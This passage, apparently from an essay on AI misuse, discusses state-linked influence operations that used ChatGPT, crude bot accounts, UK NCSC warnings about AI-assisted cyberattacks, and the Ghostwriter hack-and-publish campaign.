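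The operations in OpenAI's February 2025 report were still some way from that. Two of the Chinese groups worked during office hours, and in the group with the monitoring tool, the number and variety of requests suggested that people were typing them by hand. Cruder automation was already in use, as shown by the Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's stock refusal in 2023. But those accounts were easy to spot because nobody was checking them, and an agent would have to avoid such mistakes for months to build a following.

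People have had a similar argument about novelty in computer crime, where agents are further along. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent but had given them no new capability, and that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Organisations were still being hurt, so a tool can do damage without being strictly new.

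The agency was less calm about what was coming. In early December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

Better hacking could also help propagandists reach readers who trust the source, which better writing alone did not do. A hacked news site or a stolen account already has such readers. In an earlier campaign known as Ghostwriter, the operators broke into websites and published invented stories on them.
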